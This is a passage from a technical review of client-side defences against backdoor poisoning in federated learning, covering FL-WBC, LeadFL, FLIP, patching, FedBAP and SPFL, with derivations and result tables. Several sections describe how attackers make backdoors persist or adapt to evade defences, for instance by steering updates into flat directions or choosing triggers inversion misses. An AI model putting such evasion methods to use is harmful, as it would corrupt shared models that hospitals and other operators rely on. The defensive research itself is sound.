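w′ = w − η·g(w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new trace:

e′ = e − η·(g(v) − g(w))

If v and w are close together, the two gradients differ by about H·e. Therefore

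e′ ≈ e − η·H·e = (I − ηH)·e

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Each honest training step multiplies the trace by I − ηH.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the loss has a curvature of 2 in the first and 0 in the second, and η is 0.1. Each step multiplies the trace in the first weight by 1 − 0.1·2 = 0.8, so after ten steps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, remains. In the second weight the factor is 1 − 0.1·0 = 1, so the trace never shrinks, no matter how many steps the client takes.

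In a full round, each client takes many steps and the server averages the results, so the trace is multiplied by the average of the clients' factors. The trace along a direction survives in full only if that direction is flat for all the selected clients. Suppose only one client in ten has data that makes the first weight matter. The average factor for a round of ten steps is then (9·1 + 0.11)/10, or about 0.91, so most of the trace remains after the round. This helps explain why uneven data makes backdoors harder to erase, and why edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that few honest clients hold, can last.

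To test the theory, Sun's team measured H·e after each of ten attacks on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. After the first attack, in round 5, H·e was 3.56 and the attack's effect faded quickly. After the other nine, H·e was between 0.00 and 0.07 and the effect lasted until the next attack. The comparison is weaker than it looks because round 5 was also near the start of training, when honest updates are large and might have erased almost anything.

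A second experiment, in which malicious clients deliberately steered their trace into flat directions, is better evidence. The value in round 5 fell to 1.06, and the attacks that this change affected lasted longer.

Sun and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no server-side defence can efficiently remove a trace because H depends on data the server never receives. A server with a small clean dataset can compute its own Hessian, and retraining on such data removed many backdoors in Fenaux's tests. Even without data, the server can track which weights the combined update changes from round to round, which is all Neurotoxin's attacker needs to find the neglected ones.

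### How FL-WBC works

FL-WBC (White Blood Cell for Federated Learning) adds random noise to weights where the loss seems flat. Clients find these weights by comparing successive training steps. If the loss is curved in some weight, the gradient changes as the weight moves, so one step differs from the next. Computing the Hessian to find them would take far too much computation, since a model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

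For each batch of training examples, an honest client does the following:

1. It draws a random number for each weight from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and mostly gives small values. The operator sets the spread s.
2. It takes an ordinary training step.
3. For each weight, it subtracts the previous step from the new one.
4. If the size of this difference is at most η times the size of the random number, the client adds η times the random number to the weight. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

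The first batch gets no noise because there is no earlier step to compare with. The client needs extra memory to store two earlier copies of the model.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight is 1 away from its best value. Its gradient is 2, so the first step is −0.20. The distance is now 0.8, so the next step is −0.16, which differs from the first by 0.04. If the random number is 0.3, the threshold is 0.1·0.3 = 0.03. The difference is above the threshold, so the client adds no noise. The second weight has no gradient and does not move, so its difference is zero and the client adds 0.03 to the weight.

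FL-WBC's estimate of curvature is crude. Near the end of training, the first weight might be only 0.1 from its best value. Its steps would then be −0.020 and −0.016, which differ by only 0.004, so the same random number would add noise to a weight that matters. Successive steps also use different examples, so they can differ for reasons unrelated to curvature. Such errors may be part of the reason FL-WBC reduces accuracy.

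Noise also has to work indirectly to remove a backdoor. In the derivation above, an honest client trains an attacked model and a clean one side by side. If the client added the same noise to both, the noise would cancel in the subtraction and the trace would be as large as before. The noise might instead move the model to a place where the loss is no longer flat in the direction of the trace, so that honest training can reduce it, or it might disturb a backdoor that needs precise weights.

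The formal guarantee relies on the first of these. It assumes the noise leaves the Hessian with almost no flat directions, and gives a minimum distance the trace will move in later rounds. But a trace can move a long way without getting smaller, and the guarantee does not bound the attack success rate. The case for FL-WBC therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### What the FL-WBC tests measured

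The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, five of them malicious. Ten clients trained in each round, which had a 10% chance of being attacked. In an attacked round, the ten included all five malicious clients. Otherwise, all ten were honest.

The attackers trained the model to give false labels to one image, or ten, that no honest client had. They did not use a trigger. In the one-image case, the researchers counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the false label fell below 50%.

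Against a single-image attack, FL-WBC with a noise level s of 0.4 brought the model's confidence in the attacker's label below 50% within five rounds, whether the data was spread evenly or unevenly across clients. The attack still worked after ten rounds under the median and the trimmed mean, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80% of the values for each weight.

Attacks that used ten images were easier to stop. Sun and colleagues suggest that a larger set of false labels needs more room among the weights, so less of it fits into flat directions. The table gives the number of rounds until the attack stopped working, which they defined as the model repeating the false labels less often than it made ordinary mistakes.

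| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, even data | Fashion-MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% discarded | 7 | 9 | 8 | more than 10 |
| Trimmed mean, 80% discarded | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| FL-WBC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison favours FL-WBC in two ways. First, the median needs a majority of honest updates, and here half were malicious. The researchers chose this deliberately, to see what happens after robust aggregation has failed. Second, counting rounds after an attack measures how fast a defence removes the backdoor, which the median is not designed to do, since it has no malicious updates to remove in a round without attackers.

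Such a concentrated attack would also be very unlikely if the server selected clients at random. If it drew ten of 100 clients each round, all five malicious ones would be selected together about once in 300,000 rounds. But attackers could improve their odds by coordinating when their devices are available, and in a federation of a few organisations, all of them may take part in every round.

The comparison with differential privacy is fairer because both defences add noise. In these tests, differential privacy clipped the gradients and then added noise to all the weights, either at the server or on the clients. FL-WBC removed the single-image attack in one round on even data and within five on uneven data, while losing less than 5% in clean accuracy. For the same loss in accuracy, differential privacy needed more than five rounds on even data and more than ten on uneven data. Choosing where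 to add noise, as FL-WBC does, seems to help.

The abstract describes the accuracy loss as almost nil, which understates it for uneven data. Removing the single-image attack within two rounds lowered accuracy on uneven data by up to 15%. With ten images, the one-round results in the table show losses of up to 3% on even data and up to 10% on uneven data. To achieve the same effect, differential privacy lowered accuracy by more than 9% and 40%, respectively.

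Sun's team also combined FL-WBC with the median. This removed the single-image attack in one round on even data and within five on uneven data, with an accuracy loss of less than 7%. They present this as evidence that the two defences complement each other, but FL-WBC alone worked about as fast, with a slightly smaller accuracy loss. The experiment shows that FL-WBC can remove the attack when the median fails. It does not show that the median adds anything, which would not be expected when half the updates are malicious.

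### LeadFL and the question of what should become zero

*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) starts from a similar weakness of server-side rules. A rule that withstands the average share of malicious clients can still let in a backdoor during a round that has many more of them. The paper calls attacks bursty when the number of malicious clients varies strongly from round to round. For example, with ten clients per round, ten malicious updates spread evenly over ten rounds put one attacker in each, which a median can withstand. If the same ten updates are split evenly between two rounds, they make up half of each, and the median fails in both.

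LeadFL adds a regularisation term to honest clients' training, which is a Hessian-based penalty that each client minimises together with the loss. Such a penalty can push the curvature toward a chosen value, whereas FL-WBC disturbs flat directions at random.

Zhu and colleagues write that the term "nullifies" the Hessian, and Zhu (2023) describes it the same way in a master's thesis on the method, *Client self-defense against model poisoning in federated learning*. Taken literally, this would protect the backdoor, because if H were zero, the factor I − ηH would be 1 in every direction and honest training would never remove the trace. For the method to work as the recursion implies, I − ηH has to approach zero, which means that the curvature has to approach 1/η.

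When η is 0.1, the target curvature is 10. In the two-weight example, raising the curvatures from 2 and 0 to 10 would make both factors zero, so one step would erase the whole trace. But at a curvature of 20 the factor is −1, so the trace changes sign at every step without shrinking, and above 20 it grows.

The derivation applies equally whether e comes from an attacker or from what another honest client taught the model in the previous round. Even at the ideal curvature, then, a client that erases every trace of e in a single step also erases anything other clients have contributed that its own data does not support. Little is lost if all clients hold similar data, but with non-IID data the erased knowledge may be the reason for training together. The penalty then has to be weak enough to leave some of that knowledge, which also leaves some of the backdoor.

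In the reported experiments, adding LeadFL to existing server-side defences frequently cut backdoor accuracy from above 75% to below 10%, on both even and uneven data. On a dataset with ten classes, 10% is about what random guessing would give. The attacks included backdoors with real triggers, so these results are more direct evidence than FL-WBC's tests on chosen images. One experiment used a nine-pixel pattern on Fashion-MNIST, with a server running Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean.

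These figures are for LeadFL combined with a server-side rule, so they do not show how well it would work alone. The combination may also have failed in some settings, since it is reported to work "frequently" rather than always. LeadFL always reduced clean accuracy less than the other client-side defences in the comparison, but the loss could still be noticeable, given how much accuracy FL-WBC lost on uneven data.

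Later defences differ in what they target. In *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a penalty on the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the model's outputs change when its weights change. Keeping the Jacobian small makes the model less sensitive to malicious changes in the weights. They mainly studied attacks meant to ruin the whole model. Combined with server-side rules, the method raised accuracy under attack by 0.15% to 9.83%.

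Based on the recursion, this penalty may conflict with LeadFL's when the attack is a backdoor. In a simple model with a squared-error loss, the curvature is proportional to the square of the Jacobian. Halving the Jacobian reduces a curvature of 2 to 0.5, so 60% of the trace remains after ten steps instead of 11%. The attacker's shift has half as much effect on the outputs at first, but after ten steps its remaining effect is almost three times as large as it would be without the penalty. Making a model less sensitive to its weights may therefore also make a backdoor fade more slowly, though real models are more complicated and this would need testing.

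*FL-PBM* (2026) describes a defence that cleans the client's data before training and leaves the training step unchanged. Clients group their training images, look for suspicious ones and blur them. On a traffic-sign dataset, attack success ended close to 5%, with clean accuracy above 93%. Cleaning can stop a cooperating client from learning a trigger hidden in its data, but it does not speed up the removal of a backdoor that arrives with the shared model.

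### Ordinary training settings can do much of the work

A simpler way to weaken a backdoor is to change training settings that every client already has. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) noticed that researchers tune the attackers' settings carefully but often give little thought to the honest clients' settings. In the original test of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, but clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

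The next experiments varied one setting at a time against four attacks on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, the attack ran for 200 rounds, and honest training continued for 4,000 more. Raising honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the longest backdoor lifespan each attacker could achieve by 87% to 100%. Raising the number of passes clients make over their data in each round from 2 to 20 cut it by more than 91%.

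Both results agree with the recursion. A higher η makes the factor 1 − η·(curvature) smaller in curved directions, as long as the step does not overshoot, and more passes multiply the trace by that factor more times.

Weight decay can weaken a backdoor even in flat directions. This standard setting pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, with a strength λ. In the recursion, it adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the factor in a flat direction falls from 1 to 1 − ηλ. Increasing λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered A3FL's peak success during the attack by only 1.8 points but shortened the backdoor's lifespan by 96%. The pull makes little difference while the attacker is still reinforcing the backdoor, but its effect adds up over hundreds of rounds afterward.

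Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15, ten passes per round, batches of 32 images and a λ of 0.0005. Common settings in this field are 0.1, two passes, batches of 64 and the same λ. With about 500 images per client, the recommended settings give 160 steps per round instead of 16. If we ignore momentum and the gradual lowering of the learning rate, a rough estimate is that the trace in a flat direction would halve in about 58 rounds with the recommended settings and about 870 with the common ones. Momentum would speed up both.

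The researchers also tested malicious clients that knew the honest clients' settings and tuned their own learning rate, number of passes, batch size and other settings in response. In one version, the attackers searched over all of their settings together, which took a lot of computation. The table shows the results against this stronger search for two of the combinations.

| Attack and server rule | Settings | Success during attack | Success after attack | Rounds above 50% after attack | Clean accuracy during attack |
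|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, FoolsGold | Original | 95.0% | 65.0% | 994 | 85.4% |
| A3FL, FoolsGold | Recommended | 72.8% | 19.9% | 8 | 85.5% |
| Chameleon, no defence | Original | 72.3% | 40.1% | 312 | 88.9% |
| Chameleon, no defence | Recommended | 12.3% | 10.3% | 0 | 84.7% |

Chameleon trains the model to represent poisoned images much like genuine images of the target class. The new settings stopped it almost completely, but they lowered clean accuracy by about four points. A3FL still succeeded 72.8% of the time while the attack was running. After the attack ended, its success rate fell below 50% within about eight rounds, but its average of 19.9% was still about twice the rate expected from random guessing. The backdoor's short lifespan would have given little protection to an operator who released the model during the attack.

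*DROP* (2025) reports the same sensitivity for server-side defences, with FLAME failing against attacks that exploit low learning rates. These findings are a reason for caution about other published experiments. If honest clients train with settings that let backdoors survive, attacks look stronger than they are, and a special client-side defence may look more necessary than it is. A fair test of FL-WBC or LeadFL would therefore compare it with well-tuned ordinary training.

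Lachnit and Karame tested tuning only on image classifiers. In a regression across their experiments, honest clients' settings explained less than a fifth of the variation in attack success and lifespan, so much of the outcome also depends on the attack and the attacker's choices. When each client picked its own settings at random, training failed in four of six tests. The server's operator therefore has to choose the settings for every client, even though the defence runs on the clients.

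The claim that the recommended settings add no computing overhead is based on the number of training rounds. The model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 under common settings. But clients make ten passes over their data in each round under the recommended settings, compared with two under the common ones. A client that took part in every round would therefore make 1,640 passes instead of 494, which is more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

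### Attackers who stay

The recursion describes the rounds between attacks, when only honest clients are training, and FL-WBC's experiments include such rounds. Even so, with a 10% chance of attack per round, a backdoor that works for five rounds after each attack would be active about 41% of the time.

In BackFed's continuous attack, only about a third of the rounds have no malicious client. The chance that five given consecutive rounds all have none is about 0.4%, so a defence that needs five such rounds in a row would almost never get them.

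Suppose the attacker adds the same amount c to the trace in every round. In a flat direction nothing removes it, so after 300 rounds the trace is 300c. If honest clients halve the trace before each addition, it levels off at c + c/2 + c/4 + …, which is 2c. This is a large reduction, but the trace is still at least c after each addition. Whether 2c is enough for a working backdoor depends on the attack, and A3FL's 72.8% suggests that it can be enough for a well-optimised trigger.

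An attacker might also adapt to the defence. Sun and colleagues argue that this is impossible with FL-WBC because the attacker cannot see honest clients' data, predict which clients the server will select next, or predict the random noise, but they did not test this claim.

The argument about noise is the weakest. An attacker does not need to know the random numbers, only roughly how large they will be. It could repeatedly add similar noise to its own copy of the model and keep training until the backdoor survives most of the draws. It could also look for directions that are curved just enough to avoid the noise, but flat enough that honest training removes the trace slowly. With a curvature of 0.1 and η at 0.1, ten honest steps would still leave 90% of the trace. The team's own experiment with steering the trace into flat directions shows that an attacker can target directions in this way,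 though they tested it against ordinary training, not FL-WBC.

Experience with other defences gives little reason to trust an untested claim of this kind. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks specifically for 13 defences and broke every one with at most four malicious clients out of 20. Lachnit and Karame's attackers adapted only by changing their training settings, which is a milder test than redesigning the attack.

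Newer attacks are designed to last. *SPA* (2025) describes one that makes the model represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class, so honest training does little to undo the change. After three malicious clients took part for 100 rounds, backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds of honest training. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after round 400, and backdoor accuracy remained high even though the server ran FLAME. Honest clients did not run FL-WBC or LeadFL in either experiment, so the results show that backdoors have become harder to remove, but not that these defences fail.

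In tests reported in *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, sparse attacks had a lower peak success rate than continuous ones, at 56.7% on average compared with 77.1% under plain averaging. But they were harder to detect, and the backdoor could settle at a lower level and remain active. An attacker who can return occasionally may therefore need to overcome a client-side defence only briefly.

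Defences that change local training would benefit from more independent testing, but benchmarks tend to leave them out. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, excludes them because they do not fit its model of the system.

Some backdoors also need to leave hardly any trace in the model, since an optimised trigger can work on many inputs before the attacker has sent any malicious updates. In the recursion, e is then zero, so honest clients have nothing to erase. To stop such a trigger, they would have to change how the model responds to it.

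## Can honest clients train the model to resist triggers?

Honest clients can change how the model responds to a trigger by training it on triggered images with their correct labels. For example, if a white square in the corner makes the model answer "bird", they can paste white squares onto their own photographs of frogs and ships and keep the labels "frog" and "ship". Researchers call this hardening or adversarial training.

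Honest clients can in principle harden the model against a backdoor while the attacker is still taking part. Backdoors survive in directions where the loss is flat. Training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger adds curvature in those directions, so honest clients' updates counteract the backdoor in every round. However, these clients do not know the trigger and have to infer it from the model they receive.

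### Working out a trigger from the model

Trigger inversion searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give a chosen answer. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for inspecting models, does this for every class and checks whether one of the patches is unusually small. Such a patch suggests a backdoor, because a planted trigger should need fewer pixels than it would otherwise take to make the model classify a frog as a ship.

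Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, use inversion during federated training. They describe a trigger by a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, and a pattern p, which gives each pixel a new colour. Stamping the trigger onto an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

A pixel keeps its old value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. For example, suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. If the mask is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the pattern is white (1.0), the stamped image is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0. A mask value of 0.5 on the last pixel would instead make it 0.5·0.3 + 0.5·1.0 = 0.65.

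The client keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

L(f(x′), t) + α·‖m‖

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped image and t is the target class. L is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to t. ‖m‖ is the sum of the mask's values, and α sets the penalty for large masks.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a white fourth pixel activates a backdoor. Changing only that pixel to white gives the target class a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05 + 0.1·1 = 0.15. Repainting all four pixels raises the probability to 99%, but the loss is 0.01 + 0.1·4 = 0.41, so the search selects the single pixel. In a model without the backdoor, the white pixel might give the target class a probability of only 1%, for a loss of 4.61 + 0.1·1 = 4.71. Repainting the whole image would then give a lower loss.

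Zhang's team measures the distance between two classes by the size of the smallest mask. These distances often make little sense to people. For example, in typical models, turtles are closer to birds than cats are to dogs. Inversion can therefore also find weaknesses that nobody planted, and optimised triggers exploit these weaknesses.

### What a FLIP client does

In each round, an honest client running FLIP goes through these steps:

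1. It chooses pairs of classes to work on. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, too many for a full search each time. The client first computes ten universal triggers, one per target class, each meant to flip images from all the other classes. How strongly the loss changes for each source class gives a rough estimate of the distances. The client stores them in a table, picks the pairs that are furthest apart, and reuses the table when the server selects it again.
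2. It inverts triggers for those pairs. If it has more than five images of both classes, it searches in both directions, for example from frog to ship and from ship to frog. If it has enough images of only one class, it searches only from that class to the other.
3. It stamps the triggers onto its own images, keeps the true labels, and trains on these together with ordinary images.
4. It sends its weights to the server, which averages them as usual.

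The server needs no clean data and does not have to inspect any client's update. The last part of FLIP applies when someone uses the model. It rejects an input if the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. In the tests, the threshold was 0.3 for the two simpler datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

### What the theorems prove

FLIP's full title calls it a provable defence. The proofs cover a model with a single layer of weights, trained by one honest and one malicious client. They compare the shared model after a round with hardening to the shared model after the same round without it.

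Let v be the list of changes that hardening causes in the model's class scores for a triggered image, and vₜ the change for the attacker's target class. The first theorem bounds the change in the loss, measured against the attacker's label:

min(v) − vₜ ≤ change in loss ≤ max(v) − vₜ

A higher loss here means the model gives the attacker's answer a lower probability. According to the second theorem, the lower bound is at least zero if the inverted trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel. The theorem also limits how much the loss on clean images can rise.

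The theorem guarantees at most that hardening will not make the attacker's answer more likely. Its lower bound, min(v) − vₜ, can never be above zero, because the smallest entry in v is never larger than vₜ. For example, if hardening changes three class scores by −2 (the target), 0 and +1, the bound is −2 − (−2) = 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular fall in the attack success rate, although the paper concludes that the rate must decrease. The required closeness also depends on the real trigger, so no client can check whether it has met the condition.

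FLIP performed much better in practice than its theoretical guarantee. In a test on MNIST with a one-layer model, one honest client and one malicious client, it cut the success rate of a continuous attack from 63.8% to 4.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.8%.

### Tests against nine server-side defences

The main experiments used larger networks and 100 clients with uneven data. Ten clients trained in each round, and four of them were malicious, about four times as many attackers per round as in BackFed's main tests. The attack began after the model had converged.

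The table shows the attack success rate (%) under the continuous attack, with clean accuracy in brackets. It includes five of the nine server-side defences and each half of FLIP on its own.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (98.7) | 100.0 (80.4) | 84.7 (77.8) |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0 (98.5) | 100.0 (84.6) | 91.8 (75.2) |
| Geometric median | 100.0 (98.5) | 100.0 (85.7) | 63.1 (79.4) |
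| Median | 66.0 (98.1) | 99.3 (84.1) | 70.0 (57.0) |
| FLTrust | 20.6 (92.0) | 35.4 (74.6) | 68.7 (74.9) |
| Krum | 0.1 (97.6) | 20.0 (73.2) | 18.8 (40.3) |
| FLIP, rejection only | 51.8 (96.9) | 98.5 (79.7) | 83.1 (72.9) |
| FLIP, hardening only | 22.4 (97.2) | 30.7 (78.8) | 52.5 (75.3) |
| FLIP, complete | 1.9 (96.6) | 17.7 (73.0) | 22.9 (71.3) |

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in 15 of the 27 combinations of nine defences and three datasets. With FLIP, the attack success rate averaged about 14% across the three datasets. On MNIST, Krum had a lower attack success rate and higher clean accuracy than FLIP, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed. Krum also had the lower attack success rate on CIFAR-10, but its model was of little use because its clean accuracy was 40.3%. Krum achieved these results even though four of the ten clients were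 attackers, just over the number it is designed to withstand.

Hardening had much less to offer against a single-shot attack, because eight of the nine server rules already held the success rate below 11% on every dataset. Without its rejection step, FLIP had success rates of 0.1%, 3.2% and 7.8%, and seven of the nine rules did better on CIFAR-10. The case for hardening therefore rests on repeated attacks, against which the client-side defences of the previous section were weakest.

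### Hardening and rejection do different jobs

Rejection alone barely helped on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, because a backdoored model is confident in its wrong answer. Hardening lowers that confidence, often without changing the answer. On CIFAR-10, the hardened model still misclassified more than half of the triggered images, and rejection reduced that share by another 30 percentage points.

Much of FLIP's protection therefore depends on a check that somebody has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. A hospital that installs the shared model without the check can expect only the results in the "hardening only" row. If it does run the check, it has to decide what to do with the rejected scans.

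Rejection also causes most of the accuracy loss, because it discards ordinary images that are hard for the model to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, hardening lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points, and rejection lowered it by a further 5.8. Raising the threshold on MNIST from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the success rate from 1.9% to 0.9%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%.

### How good the inverted trigger has to be

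Training on arbitrary patches does not work. In a single-shot test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time without a defence. It succeeded at least 81% of the time when honest clients stamped their images with randomly shaped patches, white or coloured. With FLIP's inverted triggers, the rate fell to 7.8%. When the researchers gave the clients the real trigger, it fell to 2.6% and clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.0%, so better inversion would improve both protection and accuracy.

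Tusar and Sazid (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Does Trust Help?*, which tested defences in a quite different setting, federated intrusion detection, where the shared model detects attacks in network traffic. Using knowledge of the trigger suppressed the backdoor, but scoring clients by their models' internal representations did not. The defences helped only against small triggers. With strong triggers, the attack still succeeded about 95% of the time.

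FLIP does not depend on one particular trigger inversion method. Zhang's team replaced their own method with ABS, an older technique, and had each client train on the ten most likely triggers. The continuous attack on CIFAR-10 then succeeded 22.4% of the time, almost the same rate as with the original method, and clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher.

Inverting a trigger from a handful of images is a more serious worry. A patch that changes the model's prediction on six photographs of frogs may fail on a seventh, and a client with no frog images cannot harden the model for that class, so other clients have to. This seemed to work in tests on MNIST, where the attack success rate stayed between 0.3% and 2.0% across six levels of data unevenness and was lowest at the most uneven level. But these were single-shot attacks on an easy dataset, and nearly every server rule had also stopped such attacks.

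### An attacker who knows about FLIP

In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack, malicious clients ran the same inversion as the honest ones. They stamped the inverted triggers onto their own images and added the results to their poisoned training data, to reinforce what honest clients were trying to remove. The attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on MNIST, 18.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, rates similar to or lower than those of the ordinary attack.

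On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy fell to 60.1%, compared with 71.3% under the ordinary attack. The backdoor failed, and the paper counts this as a failed attack, but the attacker still lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points by working against the defence.

The test is also fairly mild because the attackers kept their original trigger. FLIP searches for small masks, so a better-prepared attacker would choose a trigger that inversion is likely to miss, such as a faint pattern over the whole image. Zhang's team did try patches up to eight times the original size on MNIST and kept the success rate below 1%, again only for single-shot attacks.

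### Patching once, at the end

In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024), honest clients search for triggers in every round but patch the model by training on stamped images only once, after the last round. The attacker therefore never receives a patched model during training and cannot adapt its backdoor to exploit weaknesses that the patches leave.

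The search resembles FLIP's. For each source class, the client keeps only the target class that is easiest to reach, so ten classes yield ten triggers. At the end, the client fine-tunes the shared model on a mix of clean images and images stamped with the triggers but given their true labels. The server runs ordinary averaging throughout and needs no data.

In the tests, 40% of the clients were malicious. The tests on uneven data used 20 clients and ran for 50 rounds. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, on uneven data under patching and under LFighter, a server-side rule that sorts updates into two groups and treats the denser group as malicious.

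| Attack and dataset | No defence | LFighter | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement, MNIST | 99.1 | 99.1 | 6.4 |
| Split trigger, MNIST | 99.2 | 99.0 | 4.2 |
| Neurotoxin, MNIST | 83.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Model replacement, Fashion-MNIST | 98.4 | 98.4 | 0.4 |
| Split trigger, Fashion-MNIST | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.2 |
| Neurotoxin, Fashion-MNIST | 56.4 | 68.5 | 0.4 |

When data was spread evenly across clients, LFighter stopped every attack completely, while patching left an attack success rate of up to 3.9%. Patching did better on uneven data, probably because uneven data makes it harder to tell malicious updates from honest ones, and a client that inverts triggers doesn't need to examine other clients' updates.

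In these six cases, patching lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.4 points compared with no defence under the same attack. The evidence is thin because both datasets consist of small greyscale images, the network had only about 165,000 weights, and all the triggers were fixed. Molina-Coronado also did not compare patching with FLIP, the most similar defence, or test an attacker who knew about the patching.

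Patching at the end also leaves the model unprotected until then. Many federations use their model while still training it, so they would have to patch every version they release. Clients patch with private triggers. The paper does not make clear whether they then send their patched models back for a final average or each keep their own.

### FedBAP: agreeing on where the trigger is

In *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), clients pool what they find. The defence starts halfway through training (round 100 of 200 in the main tests) and adds to the server's work.

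First, every client inverts a trigger for each possible target class and keeps the smallest mask that flips the model's prediction on at least 90% of its images. The server averages these masks pixel by pixel, then sets each value to 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, which gives all clients one shared mask. If six of ten clients mark a pixel fully and four leave it out, the average is 0.6 and the pixel becomes part of the shared mask.

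Each client then searches for its own pattern to go inside the mask, one that disturbs the model's penultimate layer as much as possible. This layer holds the features from which the model computes its answer, and the pattern need not push the model towards any particular wrong answer. In every later round, the client stamps the pattern onto its images and trains on them with their true labels for ten passes, followed by two ordinary passes.

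Finally, clients report their loss on the stamped images. As the model adapts to the patch, that loss falls and hardening has less effect. The server then raises the factor by which all clients multiply the loss, making their training steps larger.

Yan's team compared FedBAP and FLIP when 10% of the clients were malicious. The table gives average attack success over the last 20 rounds on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, with the highest value in brackets. The LP attack plants a fixed trigger only in the layers that matter most to the backdoor.

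| Defence | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 (99.4) | 91.3 (94.0) | 100.0 (100.0) |
| FLIP | 4.4 (15.8) | 8.6 (36.9) | 100.0 (100.0) |
| FedBAP | 1.6 (2.5) | 2.3 (4.2) | 2.4 (5.9) |

The two defences performed similarly on average against fixed triggers, but FLIP's results varied much more between rounds. On evenly distributed data, the fixed-patch attack succeeded against FLIP 10.3% of the time on average, but 94.8% of the time in at least one of the last 20 rounds.

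In FedBAP's ablation, the fixed patch succeeded 97.3% of the time without the scaling factor, so hardening at constant strength did nothing. When clients filled the shared mask with random colours instead of a computed pattern, the rate was 2.3%. This suggests that the computed pattern adds little, although Yan and colleagues conclude that every component is essential. Random patches had failed in FLIP's test, and they probably worked here because the shared mask put them in the right place.

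Part of the gain may instead come from larger training steps and more passes. Multiplying the loss by a factor has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, and FedBAP's clients make twelve passes per round, while the undefended clients make two. Lachnit and Karame found that higher learning rates and more passes weaken backdoors without stamped images. FedBAP also raised clean accuracy from 85.8% to 90.0%, which suggests that the undefended model had not finished learning. A fair control would train on unstamped images with the same number of passes and the same step size as FedBAP.

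The scaling also needs to be tuned to the attack. With 40% of the clients malicious, the researchers increased its step size from 1 to 1.5 for LP and to 3 for A3FL. A3FL's backdoor came back during training when the step size was below 3, and clean accuracy dropped noticeably when it was 4. An operator who doesn't know which attack is under way has no obvious way to choose the step size.

### Self-purified learning

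*SPFL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) presents self-purified federated learning, which works without searching for triggers. It relies on each client's own model from the previous round, which the client can trust more than the shared one.

A client keeps two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays on the client, which never replaces it with the server's average. The student starts each round as the new shared model, with whatever the attacker has put into it. The client trains both on its own data and adds two terms to the student's loss. One penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's class probabilities, and the other penalises differences between their attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to the answer. The teacher also learns from the student's probabilities, so it picks up some of what the shared model has learned from other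 clients.

The client sends only the student to the server. Any aggregation rule can combine the students, and secure aggregation can hide them. To make a prediction, the client averages the outputs of its two models.

The attention maps are essential. Without them, the backdoor's success rate rose to 100% on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10 when half of the clients were malicious. A backdoored student and a clean teacher give much the same answers on clean images, so training the student to match the teacher's answers teaches it little about the trigger. The success rate also rose above 90% with cruder attention maps that weighted all features equally.

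The full method kept the attack success rate at about 10%, the level of chance, in all ten attack configurations, including one in which nine of ten clients were malicious in every round. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1 to 3 points higher than with plain averaging.

In the same tests, FL-WBC removed single-shot backdoors faster than plain averaging, but when the attackers kept returning, their success rate gradually rose. This supports the earlier concern that FL-WBC depends on rounds without an attack. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10 points.

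Liu and colleagues evaluated SPFL on the clients' personal models, not the shared one. Their attention maps show that before local training, the student model's attention was still entirely on the trigger. So the shared model remained backdoored, and each honest client cleaned its own copy. That may be enough for a hospital that uses its own copy, but it does little for a company that trains a model to ship to new customers.

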